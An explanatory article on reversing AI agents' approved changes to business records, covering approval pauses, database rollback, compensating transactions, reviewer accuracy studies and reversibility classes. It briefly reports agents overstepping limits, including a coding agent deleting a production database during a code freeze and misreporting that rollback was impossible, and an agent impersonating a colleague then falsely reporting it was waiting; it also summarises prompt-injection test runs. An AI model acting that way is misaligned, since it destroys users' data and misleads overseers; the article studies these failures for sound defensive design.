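# Undoing an AI agent's changes to business data after a person has approved them

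## What happens when an agent's change is approved, and what undoing it can mean

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools. A business can connect one to the systems that hold its customer records, invoices or orders. Some of the agent's calls only read data. Others, called writes, change stored data or cause an effect in another system. A common safeguard is to require a person to approve a write before it runs.

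An approved write can still be wrong, and people may notice the error only days later, when others have begun to act on the new data. Unlike a text editor with a single undo command, business systems offer several ways to undo a change, with different results. One of these is often available for only a fraction of a second, and the systems offer no way to undo some effects.

### From proposal to commit

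Suppose an agent has access to a company's customer records. On Monday it proposes giving 200 customers 60 days to pay an invoice instead of 30. A manager approves the change, and it goes through.

The model produces text and cannot access the database itself. A proposed tool call is text in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Here the call might contain the name of an update tool, the customers' identifiers and the number 60. Ordinary software around the model reads this text and makes the call.

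Agents commonly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects the software running the agent (the client) to programs that provide tools (the servers). In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a unique name and a description of the inputs it accepts. The client runs a tool by sending the server its name and the input values from the model's proposal.

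Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) reported in July that its main developer kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and estimated their usage from downloads. Tools that modify something outside the model, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software development accounted for nine-tenths of the downloads, so the trend is mostly in programming, and work on invoices and customer records is a much smaller part of it.

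The client can pause between the model's proposal of a call and the call itself. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in the company's agent software, using a tool that cancels customer orders as an example. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model proposes a call to it, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the pending call with a saved copy of the agent's run. After a person approves or rejects the call, the same run continues from the saved copy. If the reviewer is busy, the developer can store that copy and resume the run later.

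MCP does not require the pause. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the client show the inputs before sending them, but it does not prescribe how the interaction should work. A server can also stop a call midway to get a confirmation. Before the July revision, this required an open connection between server and client. Now the server returns a result marked as needing input, and the client resends the original call with the person's answer. Supabase, a database hosting company, named queries that delete data as one use for this.

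People seem to be involved in most agent actions. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Having a human in the loop is a looser standard than having a person approve each write. The estimate is also based on the traffic alone, so it would miss reviews done elsewhere in a customer's systems.

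Approval determines whether a call may run but doesn't affect whether anyone can reverse it afterwards. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where long-running agents go wrong, therefore treats permission and reversibility as independent guarantees. The manager's approval on Monday would have been just as valid for an irreversible change.

Once the manager approves the change, the client sends the call, the server turns it into a database command, and the database runs the command and commits the result. The commit makes the write durable and visible to others.

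### Why database rollback ends at the commit

Databases have had their own form of undo for decades, based on transactions. *Transactions*, in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, explains that a transaction bundles several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Moving $100 from Alice's account to Bob's takes at least two updates, one to each balance, and a bank does not want the first without the second. The programmer opens the transaction with the command BEGIN, makes the updates, and closes it with COMMIT. If Alice's balance turns out to be negative along the way, the programmer can use ROLLBACK instead of COMMIT to cancel all the updates made so far in the transaction.

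Rollback can be this clean because other users see none of the updates while the transaction is open. Nobody can yet have sent a letter or raised an invoice based on them. After the commit, according to PostgreSQL's *COMMIT*, the changes are visible to others and will survive a crash.

An agent's write usually commits almost at once. According to PostgreSQL's documentation for *BEGIN*, each statement runs in its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds, unless the programmer has explicitly opened a transaction. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested what this means for an agent's tools. They used an unmodified MCP tool for SQLite, a small database engine, to update records in two test databases, and then tried to roll back. Both updates had committed before the tool call returned, and ROLLBACK found no active transaction to cancel. They tested only one tool and two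 small databases, and somebody could build a tool that behaves differently, but the PostgreSQL manual suggests the same result in PostgreSQL. An agent with such a tool can no longer use a database rollback to undo its write by the time it receives the tool's response.

The MCP specification allows a server to keep a transaction open and give the agent an identifier for it, which the agent passes back with each later call. This helps with a task that takes several calls, but not with an error that surfaces on Thursday. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains that other transactions needing the same data must wait until the open one commits, and that the wait becomes unreasonable when the open transaction lasts a long time. A company can't keep a transaction on 200 customer records open for three days in case somebody spots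 a mistake.

People who write about agents use "rollback" for almost any return to an earlier state, which causes some confusion. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly retells a well-known case from July 2025, in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's production database during a code freeze and then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. This cannot have been a database rollback in the strict sense, because the deletion had already taken effect.

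"Undoing" can also refer to the agent rather than the data. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's epistemic state (its context and accumulated information) from the world state (the changes its actions have made outside it), and finds that the two follow different rules for rollback. Restoring the agent from a copy saved on Monday morning would remove the change of terms from its context, but the 200 records would still show 60 days.

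### What remains after the commit

Jim Gray, one of the founders of transaction processing, wrote in *The Transaction Concept* (1981) that once a transaction commits, only further transactions can alter its effects. If a company has underpaid someone, for example, it makes another payment for the difference rather than changing the original. Gray called this kind of correction a compensating transaction. He pointed out that bookkeepers had worked this way since clay tablets. They never alter the books, and they correct an error by noting it and adding a new entry that offsets it.

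Gray's term covers every correction made after a commit. In the 1990 paper, compensation likewise ranges from a traditional undo to a procedure written for one application. More recent work on agents distinguishes between kinds of compensation within that range.

Restoration puts data back to the exact values it had before the write, though it is itself a new write with its own commit. Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoration. Someone must have recorded the full prior state, whoever restores it must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log, the lasting record of who changed which data and when, may meet the first requirement but not the other two. In the SQLite test, database rollback failed, but an update that wrote back the saved old values restored the record.

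Compensation is a new action that offsets the committed one without erasing it. For example, a refund offsets a payment, and a credit note cancels all or part of an invoice. Korth and colleagues write that compensation undoes effects "in a semantic manner", and that the resulting state may differ from the one that would have existed had the original transaction never run. Their example is a customer who returns goods. The shop gives back the money or only store credit, depending on its policy. But the sale may also have triggered an order to the supplier for new stock and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop has to decide separately whether to cancel the order and whether to keep the customer on the list, and no database can derive those decisions from the old values. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that compensation can also fail, because the offsetting action is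 itself another action in the world. The supplier, for instance, may already have shipped the stock.

Some effects allow neither. Gray called these real actions and gave the example of a cash dispenser. Vanlightly's example is an email, because the recipient can't unread it. The organisation can only correct forward, which means letting the effect stand and changing what happens next, with a second email, a phone call, or a decision to honour what the first email promised. Most of these effects lie outside the systems the organisation controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, notes that they often have no literal undo because the agent does not own what it has affected. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offered any rollback mechanism.

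Only 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible, typically emails to customers. This figure may understate the problem because Claude judged each call in isolation. An update to a payment-terms field is reversible on its own. But if the business system then emails every customer whose terms have changed, those emails may never appear as tool calls, and the sample would include only the reversible update.

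### The example on Thursday

On Thursday, someone at the invented company discovers that 12 of the 200 customers should not have been in the batch. The agent had selected customers by a field in their records, and that field was out of date for these 12.

An approved change that someone later regrets matches what Korth and colleagues meant by a transaction "committed erroneously". The database carried out the transaction without error, exactly as the approved request specified, and the reason to regret it arose later, outside the system.

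By now the company has emailed all 200 customers about their new terms. It has also sent five invoices, with due dates a month too late, to customers whose terms were wrongly changed. Staff, unaware of the error, have edited three of the 12 affected records.

| Customers | Number | Terms on record, Thursday | Staff edits since Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly included | 188 | 60 days | Not at issue |
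| Wrongly included, record untouched | 9 | 60 days | None |
| Wrongly included, address edited | 2 | 60 days | Address only |
| Wrongly included, terms edited | 1 | 45 days | Payment terms |

The manager approved the 200 parts as one change, but the company can't sensibly reverse them all together because 188 were right. Loading a backup from Monday morning would be worse, because it would restore 12 correct values but erase everything else the company had recorded since. On a strict reading of Waghmare and Sufi's third requirement, none of the 12 cases can now be fully restored. The company can set the field back to 30, but each of those customers has an email that mentions 60.

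Some of the questions this raises are about Monday. Could the company have held anything back for a day or two, such as the emails, while the change was still easy to reverse? What would it need to have recorded, and when, for someone on Thursday to know which terms each of the 12 had before the change, who has edited the records since, and which messages and invoices resulted from it?

The remaining questions are for whoever is dealing with the problem now. Who decides that the 12 records are wrong, and is that person allowed to overturn something a manager approved? Should the agent make the repair, or should those steps be handled outside it, as Vanlightly asks of agents in general? Nine of the records look simple. For the two with new addresses, can the old terms be restored without also restoring the old address? Did somebody negotiate the 45 days as a concession to the customer this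 week, in which case putting back 30 would be a second mistake? Does the company cancel the five invoices and issue new ones, or let those customers keep the extra month? And what does it write to 12 customers who have already read that they have 60 days to pay?

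## Why approval cannot catch errors that appear later

When the manager approved the new payment terms on Monday, they could rely only on what the approval prompt showed and what they already knew. Suppose both would have been the same whether all 200 customers belonged in the batch or 12 of them did not. The manager could not have told these two cases apart, so any method of deciding would have given the same answer in both. Approving would let a wrong change through in the second case, and rejecting would block a correct change in the first.

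A reviewer can catch an error only if the information available at the time of approval distinguishes the wrong change from a correct one. Reading more carefully helps the reviewer use that information but does not add to it. Even a perfect reviewer, human or software, cannot catch an error that depends on something that happens later.

A manager who knows that the customer data is often out of date can still reject a batch on suspicion, but this will stop many correct batches along with some bad ones. The manager can also have someone check the 200 customers against their contracts before approving the changes. This catches errors that the contracts reveal, but only because it gives the manager new information, and that information can't include anything that emerges after the day of the decision.

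### When the error arises

Some errors are already in the data on Monday, but the prompt doesn't show them. The 12 customers are probably an example. The proposed call contained the name of an update tool, a list of customer identifiers and the number 60. If the company had contracts on file that put those 12 in a different group, anyone who compared the contracts with the list would have found the problem, but the call itself didn't show it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from Anthropic's log of mistakes by its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer who sees only a job's identifier can't tell whose job it is.

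Other errors appear because the data changes between approval and execution. This gap can be long, since agent software such as OpenAI's can store a pending call and resume it later. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to mark invoice 4711 as paid. A person approves the request, but the vendor goes on a blocklist before the update runs. The update is still exactly what the person approved, even though the facts have changed since then.

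How often this happens depends on the system. *Approved Too Late* (2026) measured it in five simulations of software that adjusts itself while running. After the same fixed delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the verdicts on proposed actions had changed. Those percentages are not estimates for customer records, but the ninefold spread means that the age of an approval is a poor guide to whether it is still good. A rule that every approval expires after an hour could be too strict in one system and too loose in another.

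Execution can introduce errors of its own. If each of the 200 updates commits separately and the connection drops after 130, the company has a partial change that nobody approved. An agent may also repeat a write because the reply to the first attempt never arrived.

The write can also set off automations. In another version of the invoice example, the database has a trigger, a piece of code that runs by itself when certain data changes. The trigger inserts a notification alongside the approved update, and the database reports success. Reading the invoice back would confirm that its status is now "paid" but would miss the notification. Similarly, in the payment-terms example, the manager approved a new value in a field, and the change set off 200 emails to customers.

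Other errors appear only when new information arrives. Suppose the field was correct for all 200 customers on Monday, and on Wednesday one of them files for insolvency with a large invoice outstanding. No search of the company's systems on Monday could have found this. The manager didn't make a mistake in any ordinary sense, but as with the 12, the company now wants to reverse a committed change.

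Finally, some writes do harm only in combination. If the agent proposes a similar batch every day for two weeks, the company may be able to afford each one but still end up waiting an extra month for a large part of its income. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a less clear-cut case in a simulated software company. An agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The damage came from how these steps connected. An attentive reviewer might well have refused the renaming, but the message and the waiting would have looked harmless on their own.

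### A worked example with 10,000 writes

Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent submits 10,000 writes for approval and 200 of them are wrong, but only half of those errors are visible when the reviewer decides. A reviewer who catches 60% of the visible errors stops 60 and lets 140 through. Even one who catches every visible error lets 100 through.

If E writes are wrong, a share v of those errors is visible at approval, and the reviewer catches a share c of the visible ones, then E × (1 − v × c) errors get through. A company can raise c by improving how people review, or raise v by showing them more. The table gives the number of errors that get through for several values of v and c.

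| Share of visible errors the reviewer catches | Half of the errors visible | 80% of the errors visible |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 185 | 176 |
| 40% | 160 | 136 |
| 60% | 140 | 104 |
| 100% | 100 | 40 |

A reviewer who can see 80% of the errors and catches 60% of those does almost as well as a perfect reviewer who can see only half. If a reviewer catches 15% of the errors they can see, better prompts change little unless they also make the reviewer more attentive.

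Refusing writes on suspicion would block far more correct writes than errors here. Besides the 100 visible errors, 9,900 writes look correct, and 100 of those are wrong. A reviewer who refused half of the 9,900 at random would stop about 50 errors and block about 4,900 correct writes.

### How well people review in practice

How often people catch errors when approving changes matters for many products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. Most research on how people handle these requests comes from programming, so it is only indirect evidence about how managers review changes to invoices.

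Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers fairly good conditions in *Looks Fine to Me*. Their 36 participants used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Participants had the full requirements and could read, run and edit the code. The researchers warned them that passing the supplied checks guaranteed little, and in some tasks planted a defect that those checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks (39%).

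Participants missed the rest despite looking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, the participant went beyond the compulsory check, but often in the wrong way, such as by running the supplied example again. In one task, which involved adding up a member's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this immediately, since the balance should be zero. Participants fixed this defect, the easiest of the set, 75% of the time, and the hardest only 8% of the time.

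The confidence ratings are more worrying for a company that relies on approvals. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking the manager "are you sure?" would probably not have helped. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of defects, up from 28%, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

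People without a software background did somewhat better in an experiment closer to office work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually approved 40.3% of those seven, so they caught about 60%, as the reviewer in the worked example does.

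Yan also tested whether people do better by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act. The share of overreach this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the reason for the gap isn't clear. But a person had explicitly approved most of the overreach that went through.

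The lowest catch rate comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published this to support its own product, an automated check that replaces most approval prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a manager with real customers. The decline within sessions is probably a better guide to other settings than the 13.6% figure.

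Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This proves little by itself, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Perhaps people judge a whole plan more readily than a single command, although they may often reject a plan just to ask for a different one.

Automated review has the same timing problem. The program that checks Claude Code's actions receives the user's messages and the proposed calls. Anthropic withholds the data that the agent has read, so that instructions hidden in it can't influence the check. A reviewer of this kind would have had no more information than the manager about the out-of-date field. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the program missed 17%, mostly because it treated something the user had said as broader consent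 than the user had given. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In practice, many users stop reviewing altogether. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would allow it. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. A typical uninformative prompt asks for permission to run a setup script without indicating which files the script will change. Zhong and colleagues think the two problems are connected, because people who face hundreds of prompts they can't interpret start allowing everything.

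In the reports that showed when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% later and 8% never. The share of late discoveries could be much higher in business data, because a wrong payment term is harder to spot than a missing file, and people seldom post about damage they haven't found.

Users report a similar drift. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate this. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This offers little reassurance for business data, because an agent whose whole job is updating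 records makes such a request every time.

Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 agent actions, some of them dangerous. A program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer, who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance at the 65th.

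In this model, the best policy for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 was to send 64% of the actions for review, which let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action for review let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy let 22% through, and reviewing everything let 39% through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people, so the simulation can't establish that reviewing only some actions works best in a real company. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, as the model assumes, but even at the start they were far less accurate than the model's fresh reviewer, who makes no mistakes.

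Some people watch the agent instead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more often. An interruption can stop the next write, but it doesn't undo writes that have already committed.

### What better approvals can fix

An approval prompt could show the effects of a change instead of the command that causes it. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it added, modified, deleted or renamed, and accepts or discards the changes. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the job, and it was up to the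 user to reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed fewer interactions with the user than usual and matched the normal success rate of 99%.

For the payment terms, a prompt of this kind would list each customer's old and new terms and show that 200 emails would follow. It would help even more to include the field the agent used to choose the customers and the date that field was last updated. The manager might have noticed twelve old dates in a column of recent ones, but somebody would have had to think of displaying them. Even then, people can misread decisive evidence on the screen, as participants in the 36-person study did in 5 of the 35 tasks in which they had produced it.

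Another improvement is to tie each approval to one exact action. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which deals with coding agents, treats an approval as a single-use receipt. The receipt records who approved what, on which target, in which version and within what limits. Before the action runs, the software checks all of these and confirms that the receipt is unused and hasn't expired. If the version has changed, the receipt is void, even if the request looks the same to a person. Approval for a test system doesn't cover the live one. In the example, if the agent ran its selection again and got 203 customers, the manager's approval of 200 would not cover the new list.

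Such a receipt is useful only if the write cannot run without it. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) therefore give a separate program, not the agent, the password or key for the final action. That program compares the stored approval with the pending action and blocks the action if they don't match. The record also keeps the evidence the reviewer saw, which would help when someone later asks what the manager knew. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing such records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, but haven't compared it with an approval system in use.

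The design fixes the approved change and the rules in force, but it doesn't freeze the data in other systems. A customer's record could change after the manager looked at it, and the approved change would still match the receipt. To catch this, the approval also has to include a data version. A simple method is to give every customer record a number that goes up with each edit. The approval stores the numbers for the 200 records, and each update runs only if that record's number is still the same. The database does the check and the write together, so the record can't change in between.

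The company has to decide what the number covers. If it covers the whole record, correcting an address voids the approval for that customer. If it covers only the payment terms, a new note that the customer disputes its invoices goes unnoticed. *Approved Too Late* also calls for a justified fallback when an approval has lapsed. The fallback will usually be to ask the manager again, which takes more of the manager's attention each time.

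Zhang and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a system called EffectMatch. The application first specifies the changes it approves for one execution on the current data. EffectMatch then runs the update inside an open transaction, collects the resulting changes, including those made by triggers, and commits only if they exactly match the approved ones. In the invoice example, it finds the extra notification and rolls back the transaction, so the invoice stays pending. On 206 public business tasks, the system allowed every clean execution and prevented every incorrect commit that the researchers tested.

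This only works for effects the system can observe before the commit. If the emails in the payment-terms example had started as rows in a table of outgoing messages, EffectMatch could have found 200 unapproved rows. If a separate program had looked for changed records every evening and written to the customers, EffectMatch would have had nothing to find before the commit. When an effect has already left the database, such as a payment request to another company, EffectMatch can stop the steps that depend on it but can't take it back.

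| How the error arises | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| In the data, but not in the prompt | Showing effects and the facts behind them | Facts that nobody displays, or that the reviewer misreads |
| Data changes after approval | Checking the data version at commit | Changes to data that the version doesn't cover |
| Partial or repeated write | Single-use approval; comparing the result before commit | Writes spread over several systems |
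| Automation triggered by the write | Showing effects; comparing the result before commit | Automations that start after the commit |
| Visible only with later information | Nothing at approval | All of these errors |
| Harmful only in sum | Showing running totals | Totals that nobody tracks |

Checking the result against the approval can't help when the approved result is wrong. If EffectMatch had been in place on Monday, the 12 wrong updates would have matched the approval, just as the 188 right ones would. Running totals can partly address harm that builds up across batches. The approval prompt could show that this is the ninth such batch in two weeks and that 1,800 customers now have longer terms. But someone has to choose the right total beforehand, and the manager may not see batches that a colleague approved.

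The manager could not have known on Monday what would be discovered on Thursday, but could have known how hard the change would be to reverse. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make it clearer how hard a change is to reverse. Some of the people they interviewed already take this into account. One is wary of letting an agent delete anything, and relies on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable.

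## Classifying a write by whether it can be undone

A manager can take reversibility into account only if someone works it out before the write runs. In the payment-terms example, the request happens to include the old value, 30 days. If the 200 customers had started with a mixture of 14, 30 and 45 days, the update would have replaced all of these with 60, and a system that keeps no history could no longer show which customer had which terms. Saving the old values before the update is easy and would avoid this loss. The company also needs to know in advance whether a write can be undone so it can decide whether to ask a person to approve it.

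### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose Reversibility Classes, a shared vocabulary for classifying writes by whether they can be undone. The classes and policies in the table are theirs, and the business examples are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Business example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Looking up a customer's unpaid invoices | Act without asking |
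| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved old values | Changing a customer's internal sales category, with the old one saved | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Ordering stock that the supplier lets the company cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing an employee's access to the accounting system | Ask each time |
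| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing one customer's prices to another | Never act autonomously |

The policy allows an R4 action to run only if a person authorises it. A call with several effects takes the highest class among them.

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration: recorded prior state, authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Any one of these can fail on its own. Suppose an agent may post entries to the accounts, but only the finance director can reopen a closed month. The agent can restore an entry from the last day of the month until the month closes. After that, it needs the director's help, even though the old values are still on file and nobody outside has seen anything. A write's class therefore depends on who is acting and in which system, as well as on the tool.

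### How a classifier handles one call

Waghmare and Sufi also wrote software that assigns the classes. When a call comes in, the software looks up the tool in a registry rather than consulting a language model. The registry gives each tool a base class that reflects the broadest effect the tool could have. If the agent on Monday used a general tool that can write to any table, the base class would probably be R4, since such a tool can overwrite data that nobody has saved a copy of. The registry assigns R4 to SQLite's general write tool.

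The software checks the values in the call against an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, the call keeps its base class. A rule can lower the class for a narrow, harmless use of a tool, such as previewing a file edit without saving it. Such a rule has to specify what it allows, not just check that dangerous words are absent, because even a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading data, can call a function that changes something. A tool that isn't in the registry gets R4 unless a trusted server has supplied a description of what the tool does.

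A company can lower a call's class for its own systems if it records a reason. To lower the change of payment terms to R1, it would have to specify which values to save, how to restore them and how long to keep them. Before the call runs, the software must also receive confirmation that the old values are stored. If saving them fails, the call goes back to R4. The classifier doesn't make the copy itself and can't verify whether it is complete. A saved copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

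The last step is a gate that applies the company's policy. By default, it requests approval for R2 and above and follows the client's existing settings for R0 and R1, so a call classed as R1 may still need approval.

The software assigned the class its rules prescribed in all 738 checks. The researchers derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but not that the rules are right.

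### What MCP's hints leave out

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a coarser system. In its current schema, a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive or only add data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool may interact with outside parties. If a hint is missing, the client should assume the riskier answer.

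Clients most commonly use these hints for confirmation prompts, according to a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026). A client might skip the prompt for a read-only tool and show one for a destructive tool. But many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A dishonest server can also label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so clients shouldn't rely on hints from servers they don't trust.

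Even accurate hints have no place for the action that would compensate for a write, or for that action's cost or deadline. Labelling a write additive or destructive is a poor substitute, because cancelling an invoice added to the accounts takes a credit note, while an overwritten payment-terms field may be fully restorable from a saved copy. A company that runs both the client and the server could put the missing details in MCP's free-form metadata field, though off-the-shelf clients would ignore them.

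To compare the two systems, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes. A read-only tool becomes R0, and a tool that interacts with outside parties becomes R4. Any other tool becomes R1 if it only adds things and R3 if it may destroy things. No combination of hints produces R2.

### How reliable the labels are

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance, and its labels are still drafts. It classes 333 tools as R0, meaning they have no effect, and the other 203 as R1 (31), R2 (18), R3 (39) or R4 (115). This breakdown looks very different from the 0.8% of calls that seemed irreversible in Anthropic's sample, but the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it.

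The researchers found usable hints for 481 of the tools. For 118 of these, the hints and the registry gave different classes, with the hints stricter in 85 cases and more lenient in 33. For 20 of these 118 tools, a client relying on the hints would skip an approval that the registry requires, and for 41 it would request one that the registry does not require.

These figures can't show which system is more accurate, because nobody has independently established the correct class for each tool. The closest thing to a check is a review of 150 tools by Sufi, one of the two authors. He rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. For 139 of the ratings, he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the registry's in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six.

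The agreement was mostly at the two ends of the scale. For tools the registry classed as R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 for tools classed as R1, R2 or R3. The review included all 31 tools in R1, whose writes would run without approval, and kept only one in that class. It moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

Many of the differences came from assumptions about the surroundings, such as whether an outsider might see the change or who could reverse it. A reviewer working from a tool's description often can't know these things, which is a good reason not to take an R1 label from a public registry at face value. The company using the tool has to check the three conditions in its own systems.

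### What the replay found

Waghmare and Sufi also worked out which of an agent's calls their gate would have paused under each policy. They used the calls from 2,158 recorded runs in two public test suites, AgentDojo and τ²-bench, without running the agent again. In these runs, an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did simulated office and customer-service work. In 949 of them, the testers had planted an attacker's instructions in the data the agent read.

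The gate was compared with a simple rule that requests approval for every write but no reads. The gate also had a session guard, which tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list.

The attacker's goal was met in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the outcome to a particular action. The gate would have paused that action in all 29 runs, and the read/write rule in 18. The gate would have paused the other 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can pass data to an outsider in the address it requests. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the gate also paused 18, so sorting the writes into classes did not help it catch any more of these actions.

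The gate didn't reduce the number of approval requests either. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for the read/write rule. Over 95% of the gate's requests came from the simulated airline, retail and telecom companies, whose work most resembles changing customer records. In every run there, the two policies requested approval equally often, presumably because almost every write was classified as R2 or above.

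Simulating saved prior state reduced the total by only one, to 1,903. But the simulation covered only additions to files, and just one of those in the attack-free runs qualified. A company that saves the old values of its customer records might avoid many more approvals, but the replay can't show whether it would. It also can't show how long each approval would take or whether the reviewer would decide correctly, since no person reviewed anything.

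### Other ways to measure reversibility

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes. It uses "idempotent" for actions that leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file, though the word more often describes a call that has no further effect when repeated. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions have an acceptable offset, and irreversible actions have either no offset or only a prohibitively expensive one.

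*Revisable by Design* classifies a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. *Revisable by Design* deals with users who change their minds while an agent is working, so the test is whether the task can still end acceptably. A correction may be enough for that, even though the recipient has already read the first email.

The paper also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. Suppose an agent has five tools for looking things up, one for changing a field that it can change back, one for issuing invoices and one for sending email. Its ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. A company can calculate this before the agent starts, but the ratio counts tools, not calls, so every call this agent makes could still send an email. The paper uses the ratio to derive a minimum number of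 actions per run that are neither idempotent nor reversible. That minimum holds only if the agent uses the tools for those actions at least in proportion to their number.

The paper's main claim is that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". A better model can't unsend an email or reverse a settled payment. The claim follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, it means that once an agent has acted, better planning can't make the action easier to undo, but adding a cancellation function to the tool might.

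In the paper's experiments, a user changed the request partway through a simulated task of 12 to 15 steps, contradicting something the agent had already done. One method used the classes to find the earliest conflicting action, compensated for it and continued from there. Another undid everything and started again. Each method had 144 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. A language model scored the results at 3.07 out of 5 for the class-based method and 3.17 for restarting, a negligible difference, but the class-based method discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps per run, compared with 11.4 for restarting. The researchers had assigned every tool its class in advance, so these savings depend on accurate labels.

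Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use a score from 0 to 1 instead of classes. For each tool that changes something, a person records in advance how its effect could be reversed and how confident they are in that, as a weight w. The score depends on the kind of reversal:

| Recorded relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool is its exact inverse | w |
| The tool can undo its own effect under a stated condition | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
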